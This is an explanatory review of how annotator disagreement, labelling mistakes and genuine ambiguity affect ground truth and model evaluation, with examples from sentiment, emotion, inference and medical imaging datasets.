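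Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, try to separate disagreement caused by the texts from disagreement caused by the labelling process. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They labelled 65 tweets in a training round and the rest in seven batches of 500, and the software recorded when they entered each label.

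Pairs of annotators disagreed most often over whether a text was negative or neutral, with 1,448 cases, followed by positive or neutral, with 420. Agreement fell from a Randolph's kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the confusion between negative and neutral to the language, explaining that political and social commentary in Setswana often uses indirect or ironic phrasing that could be a statement of fact or a criticism. They call this confusion stable because it was the most frequent one throughout, and they want to keep these tweets in the corpus.

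The team attributes the late fall in kappa to the annotation process, because confusion increased across all label pairs in the last three batches. Two annotators also began to give the same label many times in a row, which may be a sign of inattention. The later batches coincided with university deadlines and tests. Agreement barely varied with the length of a tweet or with how confidently software identified it as Setswana, so the team doubts that harder tweets were responsible. The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last annotator's label for the same tweet.

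| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Randolph's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The data do not separate the two causes as clearly as this account suggests. The number of confusions between negative and neutral must have grown, so "stable" can only mean that this was always the most common confusion. The first batch had a kappa of 0.92, which with five possible labels means that about 6% of comparisons between two annotators ended in disagreement. That is roughly 94 disagreements in total among the batch's 1,500 comparisons, yet confusions between negative and neutral alone averaged about 200 per batch over the whole project. The team's comparison of early and late batches also shows this confusion intensifying, while confusions involving the mixed and indeterminate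 labels stayed negligible.

The explanation from language fits even less well with the tweets labelled within a minute. If indirect phrasing makes many Setswana tweets ambiguous, some of those 901 should be ambiguous too, but a kappa of 0.98 means there was almost no disagreement. These tweets may have been unusually clear, or the students may have worked side by side and discussed the difficult ones. The software hid their colleagues' labels, but they could still have talked. Quick labelling was also typical of the early batches, when the annotators were fresh, so we can't tell from the table how much the time gap itself mattered.

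The mix of tweets also explains part of the pattern. The final corpus has 1,445 negative tweets and only 520 positive ones, so annotators had far more chances to confuse negative with neutral. They did so about once for every negative tweet, and confused positive with neutral about 0.8 times for every positive tweet. By that rough measure, positive tweets were almost as hard to tell from neutral as negative ones were. In the European data, positive was on average slightly harder than negative to tell from neutral. Indirect criticism in Setswana may well be ambiguous, but testing that would require a count of indirect tweets and a second round of labelling by rested annotators.

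### Patterns in emotion labels

Annotators have more ways to disagree about emotion than about sentiment because there are more labels to choose from. In *CEI* (2026), which covers indirect speech such as sarcasm and passive aggression, annotators chose among eight emotions. All three annotators gave different answers on 94 of 300 scenarios. This count does not show whether they understood the speaker differently or chose different labels for the same impression.

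Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, look for patterns that could distinguish such cases. They compare three datasets:

- 1,677 passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, where three annotators could each choose up to three emotions per passage.
- BRIGHTER, whose 5,655 English texts have ratings from 0 to 3 for each of six emotions.
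- GoEmotions, in which 82 annotators chose from 27 emotions and a neutral option.

Overlapping categories account for some of the apparent disagreement. The two annotators who labelled most of the Hemingway passages entered the same first emotion for 42% of them, but had at least one emotion in common for 62%. If the form had allowed only one label, many of those partial matches would have counted as disagreements. Some pairs of emotions were especially likely to overlap. For example, when one annotator chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual.

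When the first annotator labeled a passage as fear, the second was 1.5 times as likely as usual to choose anticipation, but each annotator gave both labels to the same passage less often than chance would predict. They seem to have treated fear and anticipation as competing readings, whereas the first annotator often applied anger and disgust together.

Some annotators also apply labels more broadly than others. In GoEmotions, Öhman and colleagues compared the number of labels each person chose with the average for others who judged the same texts. Half of the 76 annotators with enough data were within about 0.12 labels of that average, but one added almost two extra labels per text. Even after allowing for such habits, annotators differed in which emotions they paired. One person might often combine joy with excitement but keep sadness and grief apart.

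BRIGHTER's ratings let researchers distinguish disagreement about whether an emotion is present from disagreement about how strong it is. Suppose four people rate the sadness in "My sister moved to Canada today" as 0, 0, 2 and 2. They disagree about whether the text is sad, but those who find it sad agree on how sad. If the ratings were 1, 1, 3 and 3, all four would agree that the text is sad but disagree on how sad. Across the dataset, disagreement about presence was about twice as high for fear as for anger, on a scale where 0 is full agreement and 1 is an even split. Disagreement about intensity, which the team measured on a separate scale, varied much less between emotions.

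Blank answers can also look like disagreement. The third Hemingway annotator labelled only 184 of the 1,677 passages. Her agreement with the first annotator, measured by an average F1 score, was 0.08 across the book and 0.39 on the passages she labelled. Some of that increase may be because those passages were easier, since the other two annotators also agreed more on them.

Öhman and colleagues report these patterns but do not claim to have found their causes. An annotator who often combines anger and disgust may think of them as similar emotions, or may pick the second because the first has brought it to mind. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an experiment that varied the order of the labels.

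### Dropping the complicated texts

Many builders of sentiment datasets have removed texts that annotators disagreed about. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues cite STS-Gold, a 2013 collection whose creators discarded the 794 of 3,000 tweets (26.5%) on which three annotators were not unanimous. Most studies that used an earlier set of tweets about a debate between Obama and McCain dropped the 33.6% on which fewer than two-thirds of annotators agreed.

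Removing these texts raises a model's score without improving the model. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues trained a simple classifier to sort tweets into positive, negative and objective (expressing no sentiment), then tested it at different levels of agreement among annotators. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

| Annotators who agreed on the label | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.53 |
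| 4 of 5 | 0.68 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.80 |
| All of the above | 0.67 |

A classifier that scores 0.67 on the wider set would score 0.80 on a benchmark that kept only the unanimous tweets. Even the wider set leaves out the 615 tweets that had no majority label or a majority for "complicated". When the team put them back as a fourth category, the classifier's F1 for that category was only 0.16, and its average for the other three fell to 0.63.

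Kenyon-Dean and colleagues conclude from the lower scores that human error alone cannot explain the disagreement. The scores are weaker evidence for this than the team suggests, because a label that three of five people chose is more likely to be a mistake than a unanimous one, and wrong labels would also lower the classifier's score. The team's screening is stronger evidence, since it required annotators to answer at least 80% of hidden test questions correctly. But those questions had clear answers, so passing them shows little about how annotators handled difficult tweets.

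Keeping only the tweets with unanimous labels also skews the benchmark towards objective tweets, which express no sentiment. These made up 78% of the unanimous group but only 50% of the tweets whose label got three votes out of five. The filter therefore removes many of the opinionated tweets that a sentiment classifier is supposed to recognise.

A dataset that keeps only texts with unanimous labels can still contain ambiguous ones. Suppose 60% of readers would call a review positive and 40% negative. Three randomly chosen annotators will all label it positive with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and all label it negative with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. The dataset would therefore keep about 28% of such reviews, and nearly a quarter of those kept would have the label that most readers reject.

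Dropping disputed texts could change which model looks best. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) tested AI models on 300 TikTok posts about a German state election. The largest Qwen model clearly beat a medium-sized one on the two questions where annotators mostly agreed, such as whether a post was political. Annotators disagreed more about whether a post was intolerant, and on that question the medium-sized model's answers came closer to their actual split. The study tested content moderation and compared levels of agreement between questions, not between individual posts, so it only suggests what might happen if a sentiment benchmark dropped disputed texts.

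A test limited to texts on which readers agree can show whether a classifier handles such texts, but its score is not a reliable estimate of accuracy in ordinary use. A company that runs the classifier on all its customer reviews cannot remove the disputed ones first, because finding them would require several people to read every review.

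## Can a labelling mistake be told from real ambiguity?

Researchers can often tell a labelling mistake from real ambiguity, but rarely from the labels alone. When four of five annotators call a review positive and the fifth calls it negative, the fifth may have clicked the wrong button or may have noticed sarcasm that the others missed. To find out, researchers can ask the same annotator again, add annotators, ask for reasons, bring in an adjudicator, or, in medicine, look for an outside fact such as a biopsy result. Each of these checks catches some mistakes but not all.

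### Asking the same annotator again

The simplest check is to show an annotator the same input again some weeks later, without the earlier label. If the two answers differ, at least one of them was not a settled opinion, but the cause could be either a slip or an ambiguous input.

Having the same person label the same items again is most useful for showing how inconsistent one person can be. For the English tweets in the previous section, one person disagreed with their own earlier labels about two-thirds as often as two people disagreed with each other.

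Giving the same label twice doesn't prove that it is right, because people repeat their mistakes. In an example from Chew and colleagues, an annotator considers sarcasm offensive but regularly misses it in "Whatever you say, boss" and labels the sentence "not offensive" both times. The label contradicts the annotator's own standard, but a repeat test would not detect the mistake. A radiologist who habitually skips the area behind the collarbone would also pass the test.

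### Adding annotators

Extra annotators protect well against isolated slips. If each of five annotators independently misclicks on one label in 20, misclicks will make the majority label wrong on about one input in 860.

Ambiguity does not average out as more annotators label an item. The 500 sentence pairs in *VariErr NLI* come from ChaosNLI, an earlier dataset with 100 labels per item. For most ChaosNLI items, the disagreement persisted even with that many labels, so a few misclicks are unlikely to explain it.

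More votes can also make a shared mistake look more certain. Readers of the hardest bone X-rays described earlier were right about 37% of the time. If they made their mistakes independently, a majority of three would be right 31% of the time and a majority of five only 27%.

Small majorities, like the three-to-two vote on oedema imagined in the first section, are also fragile. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) point out in *STABLEVAL* that removing one annotator can change a label. When that happens, the new label is no better evidence of a mistake than the old one.

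### The Dawid and Skene model

A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight, even if some are careless. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a way to estimate each annotator's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Dawid and Skene designed it for patient records, and researchers now also use it for crowdsourced text labels.

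The difficulty is that finding the true labels requires knowing who is reliable, and finding out who is reliable requires the true labels. The method alternates between the two:

1. Give each item a provisional label, usually the majority label.
2. Treat those labels as true and estimate how often each annotator gives each answer for each true label.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
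4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the provisional labels, until the numbers stop changing.

For step 3, the probability that item i belongs to class k is proportional to

π_k × (the probability that each annotator would give the label they gave if the true class were k, multiplied together)

where π_k is the share of all items in class k.

Suppose three readers, Ann, Ben and Cleo, label eight film reviews. Reviews 6 to 8 praise most of the film but criticise the ending, and Cleo thinks the ending should decide the label.

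| Reviews | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| 4–5 | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| 6–8 | Positive | Positive | Negative | Positive |

The majority labels make six reviews positive and two negative. Ann and Ben match all of them, while Cleo matches both negative ones but only three of the six positive ones. Eight reviews are too few to conclude that Ann never makes a mistake, so the calculation adds one imaginary positive label and one imaginary negative label to each person's counts for each group of reviews. Ann and Ben then have a 7/8 chance of recognising a positive review and a 3/4 chance of recognising a negative one. Cleo's chances are 4/8 and 3/4.

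For review 6, which Ann and Ben called positive and Cleo called negative, the two products are:

- Positive: 6/8 × 7/8 × 7/8 × 4/8 = 0.287
- Negative: 2/8 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.012

The probability that the review is positive is 0.287 / (0.287 + 0.012), or 96%. A second round gives 95% and leaves Cleo's error rate on positive reviews at about 50%. The imaginary labels matter because the standard method often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely believable (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023, *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*).

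Discounting Cleo's labels would be sensible if she were careless. The method can even give more weight to one good annotator than to two poor ones. Suppose half of a set of scans show a fracture, a radiologist is right 95% of the time, and two trainees are each right 60% of the time. If the radiologist reports a fracture and both trainees see none, the probability of a fracture is 89%.

But Cleo is applying a rule consistently. The model allows each review only one true label, so it can only record her different reading as error. If Dev, who also judges films by their endings, replaces Ben, the majority labels for reviews 6 to 8 become negative, and one round of the same calculation gives each a 96% probability of being negative. Ann is now the unreliable reader, with an error rate of 57% on negative reviews, although only the mix of readers has changed.

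The assumption of one true label is easier to defend in medicine. Pullin and colleagues apply the model to anaesthetists rating patients' health and dentists assessing teeth, where a true condition plausibly exists. But the model also assumes that, for a given true label, annotators make mistakes independently. If three radiologists all miss a faint nodule, the model counts their agreement as strong evidence that there is none.

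*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) argues that the original model does not reproduce the patterns in real rating data, and adds a measure of each item's difficulty. The extended model could attribute some of Cleo's dissent to difficult reviews instead of carelessness. It still estimates one consensus category per item, so it cannot represent two valid readings.

### Asking for reasons

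An annotator's written reason for an unusual label can show whether it comes from a mistake or a different reading. The four VariErr annotators wrote 1,933 explanations and reviewed them at least a month later, without seeing who had written each one. They upheld 88.6% of their own explanations.

One item pairs the statement that newspaper preprints might be priced as low as 5 or 6 cents with the claim that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the text gives no maximum price. A third thought the claim followed from the text, but all four annotators, including the third, rejected the explanation given for that label. The fourth chose "contradiction" because the text mentions cents and not $5, but later withdrew that explanation, although two of the other three accepted it.

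VariErr counts a label as an error if everyone who chose it for an item later rejected their own explanation. Counting each label once per item, 129 of 878 labels (14.7%) were errors. Removing them raised agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.35 to 0.50, so mistakes explained part of the disagreement. But the items still had an average of 1.5 valid labels each, and many had more than one label that at least one annotator still defended. The items came from a set where earlier annotators had disagreed, so ordinary sentence pairs are probably less ambiguous.

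Self-review has its own biases. The annotators saw all the explanations for an item together, so some may have changed their minds because a colleague was persuasive. Others may have defended their own weak reasoning. Of the 153 explanations for "neutral" that the writer or a majority of the writer's colleagues rejected, 92 still made sense to the writer.

Colleagues' reviews were fairly good at identifying the labels that annotators had withdrawn. The VariErr team ranked labels by how suspicious they looked and scored each ranking by average precision, where a perfect ranking gets 100% and a random one would get 14.7%. Ranking by three colleagues' judgements scored 46.5%, while ranking by the votes of ChaosNLI's 100 crowdworkers scored 32.5%. The team concludes that a few trained annotators can be enough, but the comparison favours the colleagues because they had read the explanations and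 belonged to the same small group whose withdrawals defined the errors. GPT-4 also read the explanations and scored 31.3%, about the same as the crowd.

### Separating items from annotators

Instead of reviewing labels one at a time, Chew and colleagues estimate how much of a dataset's disagreement comes from each source. Their framework separates:

- item difficulty (β_j), which affects everyone who labels item j;
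- an annotator's general tendencies (ρ_i), such as strictness or lack of expertise;
- temporary conditions (σ_ijt), such as tiredness;
- the interaction between annotator and item (δ_ij), a stable personal reading of that item.

Cleo's labels for the mixed reviews belong in δ, because she agrees with the other readers on the rest of the reviews. A reader who is harsh about every film would have a large ρ.

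The team tested the framework on VariErr by modelling whether a judge accepts an explanation:

log-odds of acceptance = baseline + author + judge + item + author–judge pair

The last term measures whether two people accept each other's reasoning more or less often than their general habits predict, which is an indirect measure of shared readings. At the baseline, the chance of acceptance is 90%.

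| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Author–judge pair | 0.23 |
| Author | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume one true label, which is sometimes hard to find, if most of the variation in labels comes from differences between items. If most of it comes from differences between annotators and from how particular annotators respond to particular items, they favour separate truths for different annotators. They conclude that VariErr is closer to the second situation.

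These numbers support that conclusion only weakly. The paper's criterion for individual truths is that author and pair variance should be much larger than item variance, but both are much smaller. Only the judge variance is larger, and it may largely reflect leniency, which is not evidence that a sentence pair has two valid readings. A judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept about 76% of typical explanations, while one who is one standard deviation more lenient would accept 97%. Chew and colleagues also acknowledge that an author and a judge may agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training.

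A separate model, which predicts when annotators rejected their own explanations, gives more support to the team's view. In this model, rejection rates varied a lot between annotators but almost not at all between items. A typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own explanations, while annotators one standard deviation above and below would reject about 21% and 2%. These estimates are rough because there were only four annotators. They also show a problem with self-review as a test, since the number of mistakes it finds depends heavily on how self-critical the annotators are.

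Two other results from the framework are less informative than they appear. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items. But an item counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, so some of this difference is built into the definition. The analysis also reports variation between "trials", which should correspond to temporary conditions like tiredness. But the trials were two ways of scoring the same label, rather than labels given on two occasions.

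### Adjudication

When annotators settle a dispute by discussion, researchers conventionally count any label that someone gave up as an error. But an annotator may give up a label either because the discussion reveals an overlooked detail or because they defer to someone more senior. Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that a senior clinician's diagnosis is always accurate, because this biases the error rates estimated for everyone else.

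In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied what adjudicators find that ordinary annotators miss. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and divided them into short sections. The chatbot had been told to include a factual error, or hallucination, in 140 of the answers. The first annotators were medical professionals, students training for medical professions, and AI researchers. General practitioners and professional fact checkers then adjudicated 834 sections. The table shows the results when two people of the same type judged the same section.

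| Judges | Both found no error | Both found an error | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass annotators | 82% | 2% | 16% |
| Medical experts | 2% | 79% | 19% |
| Fact checkers | 9% | 58% | 33% |

The contrast is striking, but first-pass annotators judged all the material, while adjudicators saw only sections with some sign of a problem. Of the 834 sections adjudicated, 402 were included because first-pass annotators had disagreed, and 389 because GPT-5 had flagged an error that no annotator had marked. Another 35 came from answers with a planted error that everyone had missed, and the remaining eight contained errors that annotators had found and GPT-5 had not.

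The medical experts found errors in 692 of these sections, or 83%. Those 692 are 32% of the 2,161 sections that made factual claims, but the true share with errors could be higher because nobody adjudicated the sections outside the selection.

Comparing both groups on the same 834 sections does not remove the effect of selection. In 70% of those comparisons, a medical expert found an error where a first-pass annotator had found none, and the reverse happened in less than 3%. But in about half the sections, no first-pass annotator had marked an error, so the only possible disagreement was for an expert to find one they had not marked.

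The adjudicators' instructions may also have inflated the number of errors. Experts who initially found no error, or were unsure, had to reconsider after reading comments from earlier reviewers and GPT-5, which they were told to assume were correct. This raised the share of judgements in which experts found an error from 65% to 85%. Adjudicators could also count false citations, which first-pass annotators did not have to check. Even so, adjudicators reached the 65% figure before reading any comments, so first-pass annotators almost certainly missed many real errors. In a second medical dataset, experts confirmed 78% of the errors that GPT-5 had flagged and the original annotators had not marked, though those cases were also selected because of a disagreement.

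A majority vote can remove a correct minority label. Judged against the experts' decisions, an individual first-pass annotator found only 21% of the errors. If three such annotators worked independently, at least one would notice a given error 51% of the time, but two or more would notice it only 11% of the time. A majority vote would therefore miss most of the errors that at least one annotator had found. When mistakes are easy to overlook, it makes more sense to check a label that one annotator objects to than to let the majority overrule the objection.

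Medical training did not prevent these oversights. On the first pass, medical professionals found 12% of the errors, students 22%, and AI researchers 37%. The groups read different sections, so this is not a fair test of their ability. The gap may be partly because students and AI researchers had to look up at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they knew.

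Adjudication did not settle the labels either, since medical experts and fact checkers disagreed with each other in 27% of comparisons. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that their study cannot separate mistakes from real differences of opinion. One way to separate them would be to return the disputed sections to the first-pass annotators with the evidence and see which labels they withdrew.

### Biopsies and follow-up

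Outside evidence can expose a mistake that every annotator made. If five radiologists call a lump benign and a biopsy finds cancer, their agreement is little reason to keep the benign label. But a biopsy result is also an interpretation, and pathologists disagree about borderline tissue, as the earlier breast biopsy figures showed.

Even a fairly accurate biopsy can make correct labels look wrong. Suppose a radiologist correctly classifies 90% of 1,000 patients as having cancer or not, and a biopsy correctly classifies 95%. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 140 patients, and the radiologist will be right on 45 of them. Counting every disagreement as the radiologist's error would be wrong nearly a third of the time. Another five of the radiologist's mistakes would go unnoticed because the biopsy was wrong too.

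Doctors usually biopsy only lesions that look suspicious, so a biopsy is more likely to expose a false alarm than a cancer that a radiologist dismissed. The needle can also miss the abnormal part of a lesion.

Follow-up can cover patients who never had a biopsy, but some patients move or go to another hospital, and a slow-growing cancer may not appear before a study ends. Treatment can also obscure the diagnosis. The pneumonia standard described earlier required patients to receive antibiotics and recover, but someone with a viral infection might have recovered without them.

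The disease may also change between the image and the later test. In the first section's comparison of X-rays with CT scans, the two could be up to two weeks apart, which is long enough for pneumonia to develop or clear. A label that was correct on the day of the X-ray can therefore be wrong by the day of the CT. Shorter intervals reduce this problem, but long follow-up is sometimes the only way to detect a slow disease.

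Even an accurate and timely result may not show why a label was wrong. If a CT shows a nodule that a radiologist did not report on an X-ray, the radiologist may have overlooked it, or it may not have been visible on the X-ray. It can help to have several readers look at the X-ray again, preferably without knowing the CT result, since people find a nodule more easily once they know where it is. If most of them see it, the first radiologist probably made a mistake. If they can't, the X-ray did not contain enough information to settle the question.

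For sentiment, the nearest equivalent is to ask the writer. Researchers who collect public tweets usually can't do this, and a writer who does reply may have forgotten their mood at the time or may not want to admit to an insult. If the writer says "Great service, as always" was sincere, that is good evidence against readers who labelled it sarcastic, but only if they were asked to identify the writer's attitude rather than how the text comes across.

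## How do uncertain labels distort a model's score?

Uncertain labels can lower a model's score when the ground truth is wrong and the model is right, or raise it when the model repeats the mistakes in the ground truth.

### Scores that are too low or too high

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are ill. A model detects the illness with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A panel of radiologists, whose labels serve as the ground truth, has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If the model and the panel make their mistakes independently, the patients divide as follows:

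| True condition and model's answer | Panel's label: ill | Panel's label: healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, model positive | 171 | 19 |
| Ill, model negative | 9 | 1 |
| Healthy, model positive | 2 | 38 |
| Healthy, model negative | 38 | 722 |

The panel labels 220 patients as ill, and the model flags 173 of them, so its apparent sensitivity is 79% instead of its true 95%. It seems to miss the other 47, but 38 of those are healthy people whom the panel mislabelled. Its measured accuracy is 89.6%, although it classifies 95% of the patients correctly.

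The distortion grows when the disease is rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients were ill, the panel would label about 67 people as ill, most of them healthy, and the model's apparent sensitivity would be 29%.

A second model, with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, repeats all the panel's mistakes. It misses the 20 ill patients whom the panel missed and 10 more, and it flags the 40 healthy people whom the panel mislabelled and 40 others. Against the panel's labels, it flags 210 of 220 "ill" patients and clears 740 of 780 "healthy" ones, so its measured accuracy is 95%, but its true accuracy is 89%. An evaluator with only the panel's labels would choose this model over the better first model. A model that copied every panel label would score 100% despite being wrong about 60 patients.

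*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues that accuracy against combined human labels can be a lower bound on accuracy against the true labels. This holds for the first model but not the second, so any such guarantee has to exclude models that share the annotators' mistakes.

A model can repeat the mistakes in its test labels for at least two reasons. Some cases, such as a faint nodule, are hard for both radiologists and software, and a model often learns from labels supplied by annotators similar to those who labelled the test set. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found evidence of such repeated mistakes in two collections of everyday photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On mislabelled images, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models did, and matched the corrected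 labels less often. Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked on the full test sets. But they estimated that a small ImageNet model would overtake a larger one on corrected labels if mislabelled images became 6% more common.

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) produced the same effect experimentally in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*. They used tweets in which experts, and later crowdworkers, had marked each word's part of speech. They replaced up to 20% of the experts' labels, trained a model on the altered set, and scored it against both the altered and the original labels. When the replacements were random, the model still did well on the original labels. When they came from people's actual disagreements, the model learned some of the mistakes. With the hardest kinds of human error, its score on the altered labels appeared to rise while its score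 on the original labels fell.

### Wrong labels in sentiment test sets

The effect of label errors on a sentiment benchmark depends partly on how many there are. Northcutt and colleagues estimated the number in two datasets, IMDB film reviews and Amazon product reviews. An algorithm compared each label with a model's predictions and flagged the labels that looked wrong. Crowdworkers then checked all 1,310 flagged IMDB reviews and a random sample of 1,000 of the 533,249 flagged Amazon reviews, with five judging each one. The team counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five upheld it. By this count, at least 2.9% of the 25,000 IMDB test labels and about 3.9% of the nearly 10 million Amazon labels were wrong.

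Chong and colleagues repeated the check because some of the crowdworkers had spent implausibly little time on the reviews. In the first check, agreement among workers was close to chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.131 for IMDB and 0.014 for Amazon. Stricter screening raised it to 0.464 and 0.556. The results for the same reviews were quite different:

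| Workers' judgement | IMDB, first check | IMDB, second check | Amazon, first check | Amazon, second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original label correct | 585 | 769 | 268 | 490 |
| Majority for another label | 173 | 183 | 302 | 357 |
| No majority | 552 | 358 | 430 | 153 |
| Total | 1,310 | 1,310 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With the same definition of an error, the second check lowers the estimates to about 2.2% for IMDB and 2.7% for Amazon. For most of the remaining IMDB "errors", the workers reached no majority, so the reviews may be ambiguous rather than mislabelled. Only 183 reviews, or 0.7% of the test set, had a majority for a different label. That figure is also uncertain, because only 105 of the 173 reviews with a clear replacement label in the first check still had one in the second.

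These numbers probably leave out some label errors, because nobody checked the reviews that the algorithm did not flag. The algorithm flags labels to which a model assigns a low probability, but Chong and colleagues found that many human errors do not receive a low probability.

Some of the corrected labels may also have been right originally. The Amazon labels come from the reviewers' star ratings, with three stars counted as neutral. One three-star reviewer complained that a sponge was thin, was already wearing out and didn't match its picture. The workers called the review negative, which fairly describes the text. But if the label is meant to record the writer's opinion, neutral is correct because the writer chose three stars.

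A label error rate of 2% or 3% matters more as models improve. A classifier with 97% accuracy on IMDB makes 750 apparent mistakes, and as many as 541 of them could be on reviews whose labels the workers did not confirm. A difference of half a percentage point between two such classifiers could easily come from how they handle disputed reviews.

Smaller sentiment datasets may contain many more errors. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) reports that 28 of 120 posts (23.3%) in a dataset of sentiment towards particular topics had the wrong label. With so few posts, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 16% to 31%. The researchers judged the labels by their own guidelines, so some of the 28 may reflect a change of rules rather than mistakes by the original annotators.

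### The coin-toss model

Correcting labels does not help when experts are split over the right label. Elangovan and colleagues use a simple probability model to show how this affects scores. The ground truth is the majority label, and p is the share of experts who choose it. Another expert with similar training would then choose the majority label with probability p. If the cases are independent, that expert's expected accuracy is p.

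When 60% of experts choose the majority label on every case, an expert who labels 100 cases has a 98% chance of matching that label on at least 50, but only about one chance in 60,000 of matching it on 80 or more. When 90% choose it, the chance of matching at least 80 rises to 99%. Someone who flips a fair coin matches about 50 either way. An expert is therefore easy to tell from a coin-flipper when experts mostly agree, but much harder when they are nearly evenly divided.

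The expected F1 score also depends on m, the share of cases with a positive majority label:

expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

Suppose a panel's majority vote labels only 10 of 1,000 scans positive, and an individual expert matches that vote on 90% of the positives and 90% of the negatives. The expert would find 9 of the 10 positives but also flag 99 of the other 990 scans. Precision would be 9/108, or 8%, and F1 would be 0.15. When positives are this rare, even an expert who agrees with the panel on 90% of scans gets a very low F1.

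Elangovan and colleagues conclude that a weak model can appear as good as an expert if enough test cases are disputed. They point to earlier claims of expert-level performance on *CheXpert*, where a model had an F1 of 0.60 and radiologists had 0.62.

### Testing the idea on chest X-rays

*CheXpert* is well suited to checking this argument because the three radiologists with whom the models are compared did not help set the ground truth. Elangovan and colleagues sorted the 500 test X-rays by how the five reference radiologists had voted on each of nine findings. They then asked several general-purpose AI models, including Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, whether each patient had each finding.

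The three radiologists performed roughly as the coin-toss model predicts. Their average accuracy was 63% where the panel had split three to two, compared with a predicted 60%, and 95% where the panel was unanimous, compared with a predicted 100%. Five matching votes don't guarantee that every radiologist would agree. If 90% of all radiologists would report a finding, a panel of five will report it unanimously 59% of the time, and a sixth radiologist will disagree in one case out of ten.

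The comparison with AI models is less consistent. The table shows the radiologists' lead over Gemini 3 for three findings: support devices (objects such as tubes and pacemakers), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung). A negative number means that Gemini 3 was ahead.

| Finding | Measure | Panel split 3–2 | Panel split 4–1 | Panel unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
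| Support devices | F1 | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Support devices | Accuracy | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Cardiomegaly | F1 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Cardiomegaly | Accuracy | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Atelectasis | F1 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Atelectasis | Accuracy | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The clearest evidence for the argument comes from support devices. Gemini 3's F1 score is 0.22 lower than the radiologists' when the panel is unanimous, but 0.03 higher when the panel splits three to two. An evaluator who looked only at the disputed X-rays would conclude that the model was slightly better than the radiologists.

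That small lead, however, arises because answering "yes" to nearly every disputed X-ray gives a high F1. The panel's majority saw a device in 29 of the 50. Gemini 3 found all 29, but its precision was only 0.60, so it must have answered "yes" for about 48 of the 50. Always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.73 on these X-rays, compared with 0.72 for the radiologists and 0.75 for Gemini 3. By accuracy, the radiologists were ahead even on the disputed cases, at 67% to 62%. Their lead still grew to 26 percentage points on the unanimous ones, so the pattern for support devices holds under both measures.

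The cardiomegaly result is weaker. The panel was unanimous on 162 X-rays but agreed that the heart was enlarged in only about six of them. Gemini 3 found four of the six and raised roughly 13 false alarms among the other 156, for an F1 of 0.35. The radiologists found an average of 4.7 and had an F1 of 0.70. Finding one more enlarged heart would have raised Gemini 3's F1 to 0.42, so the 0.35 gap between Gemini 3 and the radiologists depends on very few patients. On these unanimous X-rays, the gap in accuracy was 7 percentage points, the same as when the panel split four to one. GPT-5.1's accuracy gap was slightly larger on the X-rays that split the panel three to two (10 points) than on the unanimous ones (8 points).

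The two enlarged hearts that Gemini 3 missed may still be serious errors. Elangovan and colleagues show examples of missed cases that the whole panel and at least two of the other three radiologists recognised, and warn that such a mistake could delay treatment for heart failure. These misses show that the model can fail on clear cases, but two patients are too few to estimate how often it does.

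Disputed labels can hide a model's weaknesses, but not for every finding. For atelectasis, the radiologists' lead over the model was larger on X-rays with disputed labels than on those with unanimous labels.

Comparisons between AI models give some further support. Elangovan and colleagues also examined pairs of sentences that people had labelled by whether one follows from the other. In one dataset, four language models had accuracies of 50% to 61% on 1,599 pairs where annotators split three to two, and 69% to 89% on 5,759 pairs where they were unanimous. The gap between the best and worst models was 20 percentage points on the unanimous pairs and 11 on the split ones.

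### The mammography reanalysis

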